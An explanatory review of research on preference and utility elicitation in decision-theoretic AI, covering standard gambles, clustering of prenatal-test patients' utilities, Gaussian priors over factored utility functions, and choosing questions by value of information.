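# Uncertainty about the user's utility in decision-theoretic AI, 1990s to 2011, and its place in alignment research

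## Utility functions and the difficulty of finding them out

In decision-theoretic artificial intelligence, a program recommends or takes actions by weighing how probable each result is against how much someone values it. Those values belong to a person, usually the user, and no program can work them out from a medical textbook or a flight timetable. From the 1980s to about 2011, a fairly small group of researchers included a program's uncertainty about its user's values in its calculations, much as one would include uncertainty about tomorrow's weather. AI alignment, the later field that studies how to make AI systems act on what people want, has to deal with the same uncertainty.

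An outcome is one complete way a decision can turn out. A utility function, written u, attaches a number to every outcome in such a way that the person prefers whichever option has the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome o is under decision d:

EU(d) = Σ p(o | d) · u(o)

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions has a utility function. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so one can set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1.

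Poh and Horvitz (2013) use the example of a host deciding where to hold a party when the chance of rain is 0.4. Their paper, *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, is a 1993 conference paper that went online in 2013.

| | Rain (0.4) | Sun (0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Indoors | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Staying indoors has an expected utility of 0.4 × 0.67 + 0.6 × 0.57 = 0.61, slightly better than the garden, so this host should stay in. With the same chance of rain, a host who valued a rainy evening indoors at 0.62 instead of 0.67 would get 0.59 for staying in and should set up in the garden.

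### The standard gamble

The usual way to get a figure like 0.57 is the standard gamble, which also goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. The interviewer assigns utilities of 1 and 0 to the best and worst outcomes in the problem, which for the host are the sunny garden party and the rained-on one. The interviewer then offers a choice between having some other outcome for sure, say an indoor party on a sunny day, and playing a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The host will probably choose the lottery at p = 0.9 and the sure outcome at p = 0.2, and will be indifferent at some value of p in between. The lottery's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the value of p at which the host is indifferent is the utility of the sure outcome.

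*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes the typical form of the question in medicine. The interviewer asks the patient to imagine living with some limiting condition, and then asks whether she would take a pill that cures it p percent of the time and otherwise kills her painlessly. The interviewer repeats the question with different values of p until her answer changes. Interviewers may halve the remaining interval each time, alternate between high and low values, or, most commonly, lower p in small steps.

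Boutilier (2014), in *2534 Lecture 3*, slides for a university course on decision making, describes a "bound query", which is easier to answer than the full standard gamble. Instead of asking the person to name the exact p, the interviewer fixes p and asks only for a yes or a no. If the host prefers the indoor party to a lottery with p = 0.5, the indoor party's utility is at least 0.5. The answer narrows the interval that contains the utility but doesn't give its exact value.

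### Decisions that come in sequence

Many problems involve several decisions, with new information arriving between them, and a decision tree represents these as branches. Benabbou and Perny give the standard definition in *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*. The person chooses the branch at a decision node, the branch at a chance node is random with stated probabilities, and each leaf is an outcome. One solves the tree from the leaves back to the root, taking the maximum at every decision node and the probability-weighted average at every chance node. Suppose the host gets an infallible forecast before choosing, so the chance node comes first. The better choice is indoors if the forecast is rain, worth 0.67, and outdoors if it is sun, worth 1, so the whole tree is worth 0.4 × 0.67 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.868.

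A policy specifies a choice at every decision node the person might reach. Each policy amounts to a lottery over the leaves. In Benabbou and Perny's example, a tree with eight policies, one policy yields 6 with probability 0.6375, 13 with probability 0.2275 and 19 with probability 0.135. Its expected utility is 0.6375·u(6) + 0.2275·u(13) + 0.135·u(19), which can't be calculated without knowing u. Before the decision maker has stated any preference, three of the eight policies could each be the best.

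Decision trees get large quickly. An influence diagram represents the same problem more compactly, with one node for each decision, each uncertain quantity and the utility, and arrows showing what depends on what. An arrow into a decision node marks information the person will have when deciding. Chajewska and colleagues work with a diagram for prenatal diagnosis that has two decision nodes, which test to have (if any) and whether to end the pregnancy. Its uncertain quantities include the test result, a miscarriage and the chance of a later pregnancy. A new variable multiplies the branches of a tree but adds only one node to a diagram. Jimison (2013), in *A Representation of Uncertainty to Aid Insight into Decision Models*, a 1980s workshop paper that also went online much later, gives this as a reason to prefer diagrams for both the model builder and the user.

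For choices that recur without a fixed end, researchers use a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for moving from state s to state s′ after action a. It also has a reward function R(s, a), which gives a number for taking action a in state s. A policy here assigns an action to every state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the value of a policy is the expected discounted sum

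V = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

With γ = 0.9, a policy that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A policy that earns nothing for two steps and 1.2 at every step after that is worth less, 0.81 × 12 = 9.72. With γ = 0.95, the second policy is worth more, 21.66 against 20. The reward function plays the same role as u in a tree, since the discounted sum of rewards along one history is the utility of that history. It is also no easier to find out. Boutilier's slides mention COACH, a system that prompts people with Alzheimer's disease. It uses a POMDP, an MDP whose state is hidden, so the program must infer it from observations. The rewards in COACH represent the preferences of patients and caregivers, which its designers had to assess indirectly, by watching people and having them criticise the system's policies.

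### Why utilities looked harder than probabilities

Researchers in the 1990s had reasonable tools for estimating probabilities. They could ask an expert or learn from records, then reuse the estimates for the next patient. Ha and Haddawy (2013) point out in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, a 1997 conference paper, that the probability model stays fairly stable from one problem to the next, but the utility model must be elicited anew from each user. They found it somewhat paradoxical that their field had focused mostly on probabilities.

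Asking about every outcome also takes too many questions. The prenatal model of Chajewska and colleagues has 108 possible outcomes, and more than 70 remain after removing the impossible and very unlikely ones. Halving an interval five times fixes a utility to within about 0.03. Doing this for 70 outcomes would take 350 questions, many of them about death or the loss of a pregnancy. The patient would tire long before the end, and the answers would become unreliable.

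People's answers are unreliable even when they aren't tired. Chajewska and colleagues report that people need training before they can answer such questions, that a significant percentage still contradict themselves, and that different elicitation methods give very different numbers for the same person. Even within the standard gamble, the order in which the interviewer varies p affects the final figure. Errors cluster around the point of indifference, which is the point the method is meant to find.

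Some of this difficulty has deeper causes than tiredness or carelessness. Boutilier's slides describe an experiment, published by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1981, about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Offered a programme that would save 200 people for certain or one with a one-third chance of saving everybody, 72 percent chose the certain one. When the same programmes were described as 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance that nobody would die, 78 percent chose the gamble. If wording alone can reverse the majority's choice, a person may not have an exact utility for an interviewer to find. Boutilier notes that people misjudge probabilities too, so the contrast with utilities is one of degree. But a probability estimate can be checked against what happens, and there is no comparable record for checking a stated utility.

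Clinics avoided these difficulties by using one utility function for everybody. Chajewska and colleagues say this practice led to the uniform advice that all pregnant women over 35 should have prenatal testing. In their model, the best course depended considerably on how each woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome, so the uniform advice would have been wrong for many.

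Decision analysts also addressed the difficulty by assuming that utility has structure. In an additive utility function, each attribute of an outcome contributes separately. Boutilier's example is a car buyer who puts a weight of 0.2 on colour, 0.3 on doors and 0.5 on power. If red and two doors each score 1 and 280 horsepower scores 0.7, the red two-door car with that engine has utility 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.85. A dozen numbers can then give the utility of a great many cars. This requires the strong assumption that the buyer does not care whether the red paint comes with the big engine or the small one, so long as the overall chance of each colour and each engine stays the same.

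### Working with incomplete utilities before 1998

The idea that a utility function might be uncertain is older than this branch of AI. In the 1970s the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed what they called adaptive utility. A person expects a certain amount of satisfaction from a consequence, experiences it, and revises the expected utilities by Bayes' rule if the satisfaction differs from what they expected. In this theory, the person is uncertain about what they themselves like. In the doctoral thesis *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, Houlding (2008) credits Cyert and DeGroot with introducing the theory and adds that it had received little attention since.

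Jimison had the advising program itself represent uncertainty about the patient's utilities. Her Angina Communication Tool, meant for consultations between cardiologists and patients with chest pain, gave every utility a probability distribution that described the whole population of such patients. Answers to easy questions then narrowed these distributions. For instance, someone with a sedentary life tends to mind occasional angina less than someone with an active one. The program recommended the treatment with the highest mean expected utility. It ranked questions by value of information, the expected improvement in the decision from knowing the answer, weighed against the time and trouble of asking, which were nil for a patient's age but considerable for a set of standard gambles. Population data on utilities hardly existed, so Jimison proposed using experts' guesses in the meantime, and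 the paper reports no trial with patients. She and three colleagues returned to the idea in 1992, and Chajewska and colleagues cite that later paper as a forerunner of their own.

Poh and Horvitz asked when further refinement of a decision model is worthwhile, and they treated work on the utilities as one of several kinds of refinement. In the party problem, suppose further reflection could put the value of a rainy indoor party anywhere from 0.62 to 0.72, and of a sunny one anywhere from 0.52 to 0.62. The expected value of holding the party indoors could then be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.66, against a fixed 0.60 for outdoors, so the reflection could reverse the choice. But its average gain would be only about 0.004 (the paper prints a higher figure because of an error in the integral), so a host with other uses for the time should hold the party indoors without reflecting further.

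Other researchers set limits on the user's utilities instead of assigning probabilities to them. *Development of a Mixed Scanning Interactive System for Decision Support* (Sage and White, 1984) describes ARIADNE, a system built at the University of Virginia for the US Office of Naval Research. Users could say that a weight lay between 0.2 and 0.4, or just that one option scored below another, and the system used linear programming to find which options beat which given everything the user had said. It could also work in reverse, computing which weights were consistent with a user's direct ranking of some options. *A model of multiattribute decisionmaking and trade-off weight determination under uncertainty* (White, Sage and Dozono, 1984) generalised the scheme and added procedures for locating the conflict when a user's statements were inconsistent.

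Martin Weber took a similar approach in Germany. His *A Method of Multiattribute Decision Making with Incomplete Information* has people rate hypothetical options as wholes and derives the set of utility functions that fit the ratings. *Preference Programming*, a later paper on such methods, cites Weber's *Decision making with incomplete information* (1987) in support of asking what tentative conclusions can be drawn from incomplete information, given how much effort it takes to get complete information.

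Ha and Haddawy used limits of this kind to choose the next question. They assumed that utility was a weighted sum of known functions, one for each attribute, with unknown weights. If one plan's average score on every attribute is at least as high as another's, it is at least as good overall whatever the weights, and the program can drop the other. This rule can fail when utility is not additive, as in their example where utility is the product of two scores. One plan yields the scores (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chances. It averages 1/2 on each attribute, but one score is always zero, so its expected utility is 0. A rival plan averages only 5/12 on each attribute but has a higher expected utility, 1/18.

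When too many plans survive, the program picks the two attributes that rank them most differently and asks how the user would trade one against the other. In 500 random trials, this rule eliminated on average 89 percent as many plans as the best possible first question, compared with 65 percent for a randomly chosen pair of attributes. Ha and Haddawy also tried it on the treatment of deep venous thrombosis, with death, pulmonary embolism, bleeding and cost as the attributes. Dominance alone cut 1,022 plans to 91. The trade-off between bleeding and embolism reduced these to 25, and a further trade-off with death left 4, before the program had asked for any trade-off against cost. In this case the answers also determined the weight on cost, since the four weights must add up to 1, so the program had the complete utility function and could identify the best plan.

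## Treating a user's utility as a random variable

In the 1980s Jimison wanted to describe patients' utilities with probability distributions, but there was hardly any data to build them from. By the late 1990s many medical centres were collecting utility functions from patients for cost-benefit studies of new treatments. Chajewska and colleagues at Stanford University saw that a program could also use this data, such as how earlier patients felt about a miscarriage, to make a rough estimate of a new patient's utilities before asking her any questions.

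Treating a utility as a random variable means replacing the single unknown number u(o) with a probability distribution over its possible values. The patient's own preferences may be definite, since the distribution describes only the program's information about them. If 80 of 100 earlier patients rated some outcome above 0.6, the program can start with an 80 percent probability that a new patient would do the same, and revise this figure by Bayes' rule as she answers questions. The starting distribution is called the prior over utilities, and it is reasonable only if the new patient comes from the same population as the earlier ones.

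### Sorting users into clusters

The first Stanford system used data from past patients but no explicit probability distribution over utility functions. In *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, a 1998 conference paper that went online later, Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (2013) assumed that most people's utility functions fall into a few clusters. The system then only has to find out which cluster a new user belongs to. It bases its advice on the cluster's prototype, a stored utility function that stands in for hers.

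Similarity needs some care here. Comparing two functions outcome by outcome would give a rare miscarriage the same weight as a healthy birth, which is far more probable. The Stanford group instead measured what a user would lose by following advice meant for someone else. Let s(u) be the best strategy under the user's own function u, and s(p) the best strategy under the prototype p. The utility loss is

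UL(u, p) = EU_u(s(u)) − EU_u(s(p))

where the subscript means that both strategies are valued with the user's own numbers. The distance between two functions is the average of the losses in the two directions.

Suppose the party host, who faces a 0.4 chance of rain, is joined by two others who differ only in how they value a rainy party indoors. The three hosts value it at 0.67, 0.62 and 0.90. The garden has an expected utility of 0.60 for all three, while staying in has an expected utility of 0.61, 0.59 and 0.70 respectively. The first two hosts have the closest values but should make different choices, and the distance between them is 0.01. The first and third should both stay in despite their very different values, so the distance between them is zero and they belong in the same cluster.

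The data came from women considering prenatal tests for Down's syndrome. Of 70 utility functions, 55 had no missing values, and each covered 22 outcomes. The clustering algorithm started with each function in its own cluster and repeatedly merged the two closest clusters. For each maternal age, from the teens to 45, the women fell into four clusters, with zero distance between members of the same cluster. Only four of the 18 possible strategies were best for anyone in the database.

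The program assigns a new woman to a cluster by working through a tree of yes-or-no questions. Some ask which of two outcomes she prefers, and others, called bound queries, compare an outcome with a fixed lottery. At each branch, the algorithm picks the question that best separates the clusters, but it avoids thresholds with recorded values close on either side, because women near the threshold would find the question hard. The tree for teenage patients needed at most six answers and the one for 45-year-olds at most five, compared with 22 exact utilities in a full interview. When tested on women whose data had not been used to build the tree, the loss fell steadily as the training set grew. The loss stayed higher at age 45, probably because Down's syndrome and miscarriage are more likely then and small differences in utility can change the best strategy.

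The tree ends in one cluster whether the fit is good or bad, and it gives no measure of how certain the match is. Chajewska and colleagues pointed out two years later that the method guarantees nothing about the loss from its final advice. A probability distribution over utility functions would make it possible to estimate that loss.

### Utilities built from overlapping parts

Chajewska and Koller (2013) tried to learn such a distribution in *Utilities as Random Variables*, a paper from 2000. The 108 outcomes of the prenatal model are combinations of five attributes: the test (none, chorionic villus sampling or amniocentesis), fetal status (normal or affected), pregnancy loss (none, miscarriage or termination), what the woman knows about the fetus (nothing, the truth or something false), and whether she later has a successful pregnancy. Learning a distribution over 108 separate utilities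 would require an enormous database, so they looked for utility functions that can be built from smaller pieces.

A factored utility function is a sum of subutility functions, each of which depends on only some of the attributes:

u(x) = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + u_r(c_r)

Here c₁ stands for the values of the first set of attributes, c₂ for those of the second, and so on. If every set holds a single attribute, this is the car buyer's additive utility function.

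The 1995 paper *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) gives a small example of how additivity fails. Someone values being healthy and wealthy at 5, healthy but poor at 2, wealthy but ill at 1, and poor and ill at 0. A lottery with equal chances of all four has an expected utility of 2. A lottery with equal chances of both health and wealth or neither has an expected utility of 2.5. Each lottery offers an even chance of health and an even chance of wealth, so they would have the same expected utility under any additive utility function.

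The remedy is to let the sets of attributes overlap. A person's preferences show generalized additive independence over some sets of attributes if she is indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities to every combination of values within each set. Bacchus and Grove named this condition and proved that it holds exactly when her utility function is a sum of subutilities over those sets. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, trace the model to earlier work by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, who called it interdependent value additivity.

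Consider three attributes A, B and C with the sets {A,B}, {B,C} and {C,A}, so that every pair has a subutility function but there is none for all three together. Let A be the destination of a holiday, B the weather and C the company, with these utilities:

| | Sun, with children | Sun, alone | Rain, with children | Rain, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 9 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| City | 5 | 7 | 2 | 5 |

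No two of these attributes are additively independent, even with the third held fixed. Still, taking the children along raises the beach's advantage over the city by 4 points both in the sun (from 0 to 4) and in the rain (from −3 to 1). The factorization requires only that these two increases be equal, so any seven of the eight numbers determine the last. That removes just one number here, but if each attribute had ten values, 271 numbers would be enough instead of 1,000.

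Subutilities have no meaning on their own. One could add 10 to every sunny entry in the table for destination and weather, and subtract 10 from every sunny entry in the table for weather and company, without changing the value of any holiday. Braziunas and Boutilier show that such a shift can even reverse the order of two subutilities. It makes little sense, then, to ask a person for one directly. Chajewska and Koller worked from answers about whole outcomes and let an algorithm find the factorization. To give every utility function just one description, they wrote it as a weighted sum of fixed building blocks. With a = 1 for the beach and −1 for the city, b = 1 for sun and −1 for rain, and c = 1 with the children and −1 without, the holiday table becomes

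u = 5 + 0.25a + 2b − 0.25c + 0.75ab + 0.25bc + ca

A term in abc would appear only if all three attributes interacted jointly. The seven weights are what the population model has to describe.

### A model of the population

The model assumes that each person belongs to one of several types, which the program cannot observe. Each type has its own factorization and therefore its own list of weights. Within a type t, the weights w vary between people according to a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to several dimensions. It has a vector of averages μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records, for instance, whether people who give one weight a high value tend to give another a high value too. The weights fix a person's utility for every outcome, and the answers she gives are these utilities plus random error:

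w ~ N(μ, Σ)

u = Aw + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The matrix A contains the values of the building blocks for each outcome, and σ² is the variance of the error. All of these can differ between types.

Given a person's type and her answers u, her most probable weights are those that minimise

E(w) = (1/2σ²) Σₒ (Aₒw − uₒ)² + ½ (w − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − μ)

where Aₒw is the utility that the weights w imply for outcome o. The first term grows as the weights depart from her answers, and the second as they depart from the average for her type. With a single outcome the calculation is easy to follow. Suppose women of one type rate it at 0.6 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and errors in the answers have a standard deviation of 0.2. A woman of this type answers 0.9. Each figure counts in proportion to one over its variance, 100 for the average and 25 for the answer, so the estimate is (100 × 0.6 +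 25 × 0.9)/125 = 0.66. The model attributes most of her surprising answer to error. In tests on artificial data, where the true weights were known, estimates of this kind had smaller errors than a plain least-squares fit to the answers.

The database doesn't record each woman's type, so Chajewska and Koller fitted the model by expectation-maximization. The algorithm starts with a guess at all the parameters. It then calculates how probable each type is for each woman and what her weights would be under each type, and uses these results to recalculate the parameters. In the recalculation, a woman who is 70 percent likely to belong to the first type counts as 0.7 of a member of that type. The algorithm repeats these two steps until the parameters stop changing significantly, and it can handle missing answers.

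A second search runs around this one to find the factorizations. At each step, it adds an attribute to a set, deletes one, or starts a new set, then refits the model and keeps the change if the score goes up. It restarts from random points to avoid getting stuck. The score approximates the probability of the data under a given structure, averaged over the possible values of the structure's parameters. A structure with more interactions can fit the data more closely, but because of this averaging, it scores higher only if the fit improves enough.

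### The prenatal data and the artificial data

The prenatal utilities came from *Can Preference Scores for Discrete States Be Used to Derive Preference Scores* (Kuppermann, Shiboski and colleagues, 1997), which reports interviews with 121 pregnant women who faced a choice between the two tests. A woman's score for a whole sequence of events, such as a test followed by a miscarriage and then a later birth, was hard to predict from her scores for the separate events. Average scores were much easier to predict, and regression models explained 82 to 85 percent of their variation under one of the two rating methods. Kuppermann and colleagues concluded that a patient making her own decision should rate whole sequences. But interviewers could cover only about ten outcomes an hour, so a full interview would have taken more than six hours even after Chajewska and Koller cut the 108 outcomes to 66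 by removing very unlikely ones.

Chajewska and Koller used records from the 51 of 70 women who had completed the entire interview. These women had rated 22 outcomes by two methods, the standard gamble and a visual analog scale, on which the person marks a point on a line between the worst and best outcomes. Because the two methods disagree, they fitted a separate model to each set of ratings. They treated the 44 outcomes the women had not rated as missing data. They tried models with one, two and three types (which they call clusters), and the three-type model scored best on both sets. Models also scored better when the types had different factorizations than when all types shared one.

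The structures linked the woman's feelings about losing the pregnancy to the status of the fetus and to a future pregnancy. The second link is plausible. Chajewska and colleagues pointed out in 1998 that one can generally assume a woman would like to conceive again after a miscarriage, but not that she would otherwise. Kuppermann reported in *Preferences of women facing a prenatal diagnostic choice* that women rated a pregnancy loss at 0.91 to 0.93 if a later birth followed and at 0.84 to 0.86 if none did.

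Chajewska and Koller warned that their database was too small for these models to represent the true structure of the population. Their experiments with artificial data give a rough idea of how much more data they needed. They invented a problem with three attributes and 12 outcomes, generated utility functions from known structures, and counted how many functions the search needed to recover each structure.

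| Source of the artificial utility functions | Sample size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One type, additive | at most 2 | correct |
| One type, two overlapping pairs of attributes | 100–750 | correct |
| One type, all three attributes interacting | 200–500 | correct |
| Two types | 10–100 | one additive and one fully interacting type, whatever the truth |
| Two types | 1,000–5,000 | correct, or wrong about one attribute in one subutility |

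The sample of 51 women is within the range of sizes where the search always found two types with different factorizations, even when the true factorizations were the same. The women's data also posed a harder problem, with five attributes and up to three types. The better score for differing factorizations is therefore weak evidence that women's utilities differ in this way. The number of types is also uncertain, because three was the largest number tried.

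The number of parameters supports the same conclusion. In the prenatal domain, even a fully additive type has nine weights, which require 54 parameters, made up of nine averages and 45 variances and covariances. With three such types, there would be an average of 17 women per type to determine them. Much of the fitted model must therefore come from the starting assumptions about its parameters, which the method needs in order to run.

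When Chajewska and colleagues used the same 51 women to test an algorithm for choosing questions, they dropped the types and the correlations because, they wrote, the database was too small to learn anything more complex than an uncorrelated Gaussian. In that model, a woman's answer about one outcome doesn't help the program estimate her utility for any other. The program starts with the population's average and spread for each outcome and can learn more only from her answers about that outcome.

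### A user unlike anyone in the database

The 1998 system places a patient in one of its clusters and recommends that cluster's strategy even if nobody in the database shares her views. If the best strategy for her is one of the 14 that suited no earlier woman, the system can't recommend it, whatever answers she gives.

Chajewska and Koller's model gives a probability to every set of answers, so it can flag a user whose answers are very improbable. The interviewer can then ask her more questions to check for fatigue or misunderstanding. They also recommended asking every user a few redundant questions and comparing her answers with the program's predictions, to check that the factorization suits her. A Gaussian distribution rules out no value, so enough consistent answers will outweigh the prior. In the earlier example, sixteen answers of 0.9 would move the estimate from 0.66 to 0.84 if their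 errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a user who answers the same question sixteen times is likely to repeat her errors.

Noticing that she is unusual is harder than this suggests. In the same example, the variation between women and the errors in their answers together give a standard deviation of about 0.22. Nearly one answer in five would be at least as far from the average as her first answer of 0.9, so hers would hardly stand out. She may also be unusual only in her feelings about an outcome the program never mentions, and because the prior is meant to shorten the interview, the program has fewer chances to find this out. If the attributes interact in her preferences in a way that no type allows, no set of weights can reproduce her utilities, and the model will treat the difference as error. Redundant questions might expose the problem, but the program would then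 have to give up the factorization for her and ask about outcomes one at a time, which would make the interview long again.

Such patients could be missing from a database of 51 women without being very rare. If one woman in a hundred holds a given view, a random sample of 51 has about a 60 percent chance (0.99⁵¹) of including none of them. The 51 were also not a random sample of pregnant women, because the study recruited them from counselling sessions at a prenatal diagnosis centre in San Francisco. The sessions were for women who had yet to decide which test to have or, in some cases, whether to have one. Women who had already ruled out testing would have had little reason to attend.

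Preferences can differ between whole groups too. *The impact of psychological distance on preferences for prenatal screening and diagnosis* reports a Canadian survey experiment in which pregnant women were willing to pay more for better tests than women who weren't pregnant, and cared less about changes in cost. A program with a prior from one of these groups would start with the wrong averages for the other, and a check for individual outliers could easily miss a modest shift that affects everybody. Chajewska and Koller hoped to extend the model to such differences. For example, people who have lived through an outcome tend to give it a higher utility than people who only imagine it, and the model could make the distribution depend on that experience. This would divide the database into still smaller groups.

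## Choosing questions by the value of their answers

With a prior over utilities, a program can advise a new patient before she answers any questions. Each question takes her time and effort, and some answers couldn't change the advice. A woman who has ruled out amniocentesis, for example, gains nothing by rating outcomes that only amniocentesis can lead to. Boutilier made this general point in his 2002 paper *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, and noted that researchers had hardly explored the trade-off between the effort of elicitation and its effect on the decision. He wrote that the main exception was the work of Chajewska and colleagues, whose program picks each question by how much the answer should improve the decision.

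### What an answer is worth

They measured this improvement by the value of information, a concept they credit to Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). The value of a question q is the expected utility of deciding after hearing the answer, minus the expected utility of deciding straight away:

VoI(q) = Σₐ P(a) · max EU(d | a) − max EU(d)

The sum runs over the possible answers a, each weighted by its probability, and each maximum is over the possible decisions d. If the same decision is best whatever the answer, the two terms are equal and the question has no value. The formula is the same whether the unknown is tomorrow's weather or the user's utility for an indoor party on a rainy day.

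Suppose a patient can have a safe treatment with a utility of 0.6. A second treatment leads to an outcome she has not yet rated, and the program's prior for its utility is uniform between 0 and 1. The second treatment's expected utility is therefore 0.5, so without asking her anything, the program should recommend the safe treatment.

Now let the program ask whether the second treatment's utility is above 0.6. In practice this is a bound query: would she take this outcome over a lottery with a 60 percent chance of the best outcome and a 40 percent chance of the worst? With probability 0.4 she says yes. The utility then lies between 0.6 and 1, or 0.8 on average, and the program switches to the second treatment. With probability 0.6 she says no, and it stays with the safe one. The expected utility is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68, so the question is worth 0.08. Other questions are worth less:

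| Is the utility above … | Chance of a yes | Best expected utility after a yes | After a no | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.60 (safe) | 0.60 (safe) | 0.600 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.60 (safe) | 0.635 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 (safe) | 0.675 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 (safe) | 0.680 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.60 (safe) | 0.635 |

Learning the exact utility would also raise the expected utility to 0.68, since this decision depends only on whether the utility is above or below 0.6. A full standard gamble, with its long series of questions, would be worth no more here than the single yes-or-no question.

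One could instead choose the question that gives the program the most information about the utility itself. Abbas (2004), in *Entropy methods for adaptive utility elicitation*, picks the question that most reduces entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. By that standard, the question about 0.5 is the best in the table because its two answers are equally likely. It yields one bit of information, while the question about 0.6 yields 0.97 bits. The two criteria differ only slightly in this example, but they can differ greatly. If there were a third outcome that neither treatment could lead to, a question about the midpoint of its possible utilities would also yield one bit but have no value for the decision. Reducing entropy makes more sense when the aim is to measure a person's utilities for their own sake, or for many later decisions that nobody can list yet.

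### From the prior to a recommendation

The program of Chajewska and colleagues alternates between analysing the decision and questioning the patient. It starts from the prior and finds the strategy with the highest expected utility, averaged over all the utility functions she might have. This is easier than it sounds. For any strategy s, the average is

E[EU(s)] = Σₒ p(o | s) · E[u(o)]

so the program can replace every unknown utility with its mean and solve the influence diagram in the usual way. How uncertain a utility is makes no difference to the recommendation at this stage. It does make a difference to whether the program should ask about it.

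Next the program estimates how much the patient might lose if it stopped now. If her true utility function is u, the best strategy for her is s(u), and the program's current recommendation is ŝ, then

expected loss = E[EU_u(s(u)) − EU_u(ŝ)]

with the average taken over the program's current distribution for u. The quantity in brackets is the same utility loss that the 1998 system used to compare patients. An exact calculation would require working out the region of utility functions in which each strategy is best, which is impractical. The program therefore draws utility functions at random from its distribution, solves the influence diagram for each one, records the loss from following ŝ, and averages the results.

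Chajewska and colleagues bound the number of samples needed using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how likely a sample average is to be far from the true average. A loss between 0 and L has a variance of at most L²/4, so L²/(4ε²δ) samples put the sample average within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if no loss can exceed 0.2, 500 samples keep the error to at most 0.02 with at least 95 percent probability.

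If the expected loss is below a threshold chosen in advance, the program stops and recommends ŝ. In the example with two treatments, a patient who takes the safe one loses nothing if the other's utility is below 0.6, and loses the difference if it is above. Her average loss is 0.08, which is also the value of learning the utility exactly. In general, the expected loss equals the value of perfect information about the user's utilities. The threshold therefore limits how much further questions could improve the result on average. When the expected loss has fallen to 0.02, even learning the utilities exactly would improve the result by only 0.02 on average.

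If the loss is still too high, the program computes the value of information of each candidate question, asks the best one, and revises its distribution. A yes to the question about 0.6 leaves a uniform distribution from 0.6 to 1. The program then goes back to the first step with the new means. Its next question will often be about a different outcome, unlike in a standard gamble.

### Why few questions need checking

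Each question compares an outcome's utility with a number between 0 and 1, called the split point. There are infinitely many split points, so the program can't calculate the value of asking about each one. Chajewska and colleagues proved that it only needs to consider the points where two strategies tie.

If every other utility is held at its mean and only the utility of a single outcome o varies, the expected utility of a strategy s is a straight line with slope p(o | s), the probability that s leads to o. In the example, the line for the safe treatment is flat at 0.6, and the line for the second treatment rises from 0 to 1, crossing the first at 0.6.

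Suppose the program asks whether a patient's utility is above a split point x, and would recommend strategy A after a no and strategy B after a yes. The lines for A and B cross at another point t. If x is below t, patients whose utility lies between x and t will say yes and get B, although A would be better for them. Moving the split point up to t gives these patients A and changes nothing for anyone else, so the expected utility can't fall. If x is above t, the same argument applies to moving it down to t. A third strategy may be better still after one of the answers, but that can only add to the value of asking about t.

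The table above shows an example of this. One patient in ten has a utility between 0.5 and 0.6. After the question about 0.5, the program gives these patients the second treatment, and they lose an average of 0.05. Averaged over all patients, the loss is 0.005, which is the difference between 0.675 and 0.680.

Only some of the ties need checking. A strategy is viable for an outcome if it is best for some value of that outcome's utility. Twenty viable strategies form 190 pairs, each with a possible tie, but at most 39 of these ties are candidates. As the split point moves up from 0 to 1, the average utility rises both among the patients who would say no and among those who would say yes. Plotted against a group's average utility, each strategy's expected utility is a straight line. Two straight lines cross only once, so a strategy that stops being the best for a group never becomes the best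 for it again. Each group therefore changes strategy at most 19 times. Together, the two groups' changes divide the range into at most 39 stretches, each with one pair of strategies and one tie to check.

This would help little if there were too many viable strategies, and the total number of strategies grows exponentially with the size of the tree. For example, if a test has ten possible results and the patient chooses between two treatments after seeing the result, the tree has only 31 nodes (one for the test result, ten for the decisions and 20 leaves) but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strategies. However, Chajewska and colleagues proved that the strategies viable for any one outcome can't outnumber the nodes of the tree.

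The proof works upwards from the leaves, each of which has one straight line. At a decision node, the program keeps whichever line is highest at each value of the utility, so it may discard lines but never adds any. At a chance node, it takes a weighted average of the functions from the branches below, each made up of straight segments. The average can only bend where one of those functions bends, so it has no more segments than they have in total. At the root, there is therefore at most one viable strategy per leaf, and so no more viable strategies than nodes in the tree. The number is lower still in the example, where each of the ten choices can switch at most once as the utility rises, so at most 11 of the 1,024 strategies are viable. The program has to go through the whole tree anyway to find its recommendation, so a number of calculations proportional to the tree's size is practical.

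All this assumes that an answer about one outcome gives no information about the others. That is often wrong, since a woman probably feels similarly about two outcomes that both involve a child with Down's syndrome. The method still works if the prior is a correlated Gaussian, because the expected value of each other utility is then a linear function of the one asked about. Suppose two such outcomes each have a mean utility of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, with a correlation of 0.8. If a woman rates the first above 0.5, its mean rises to 0.58, and the program can raise the mean of the second to about 0.56 without asking about it.

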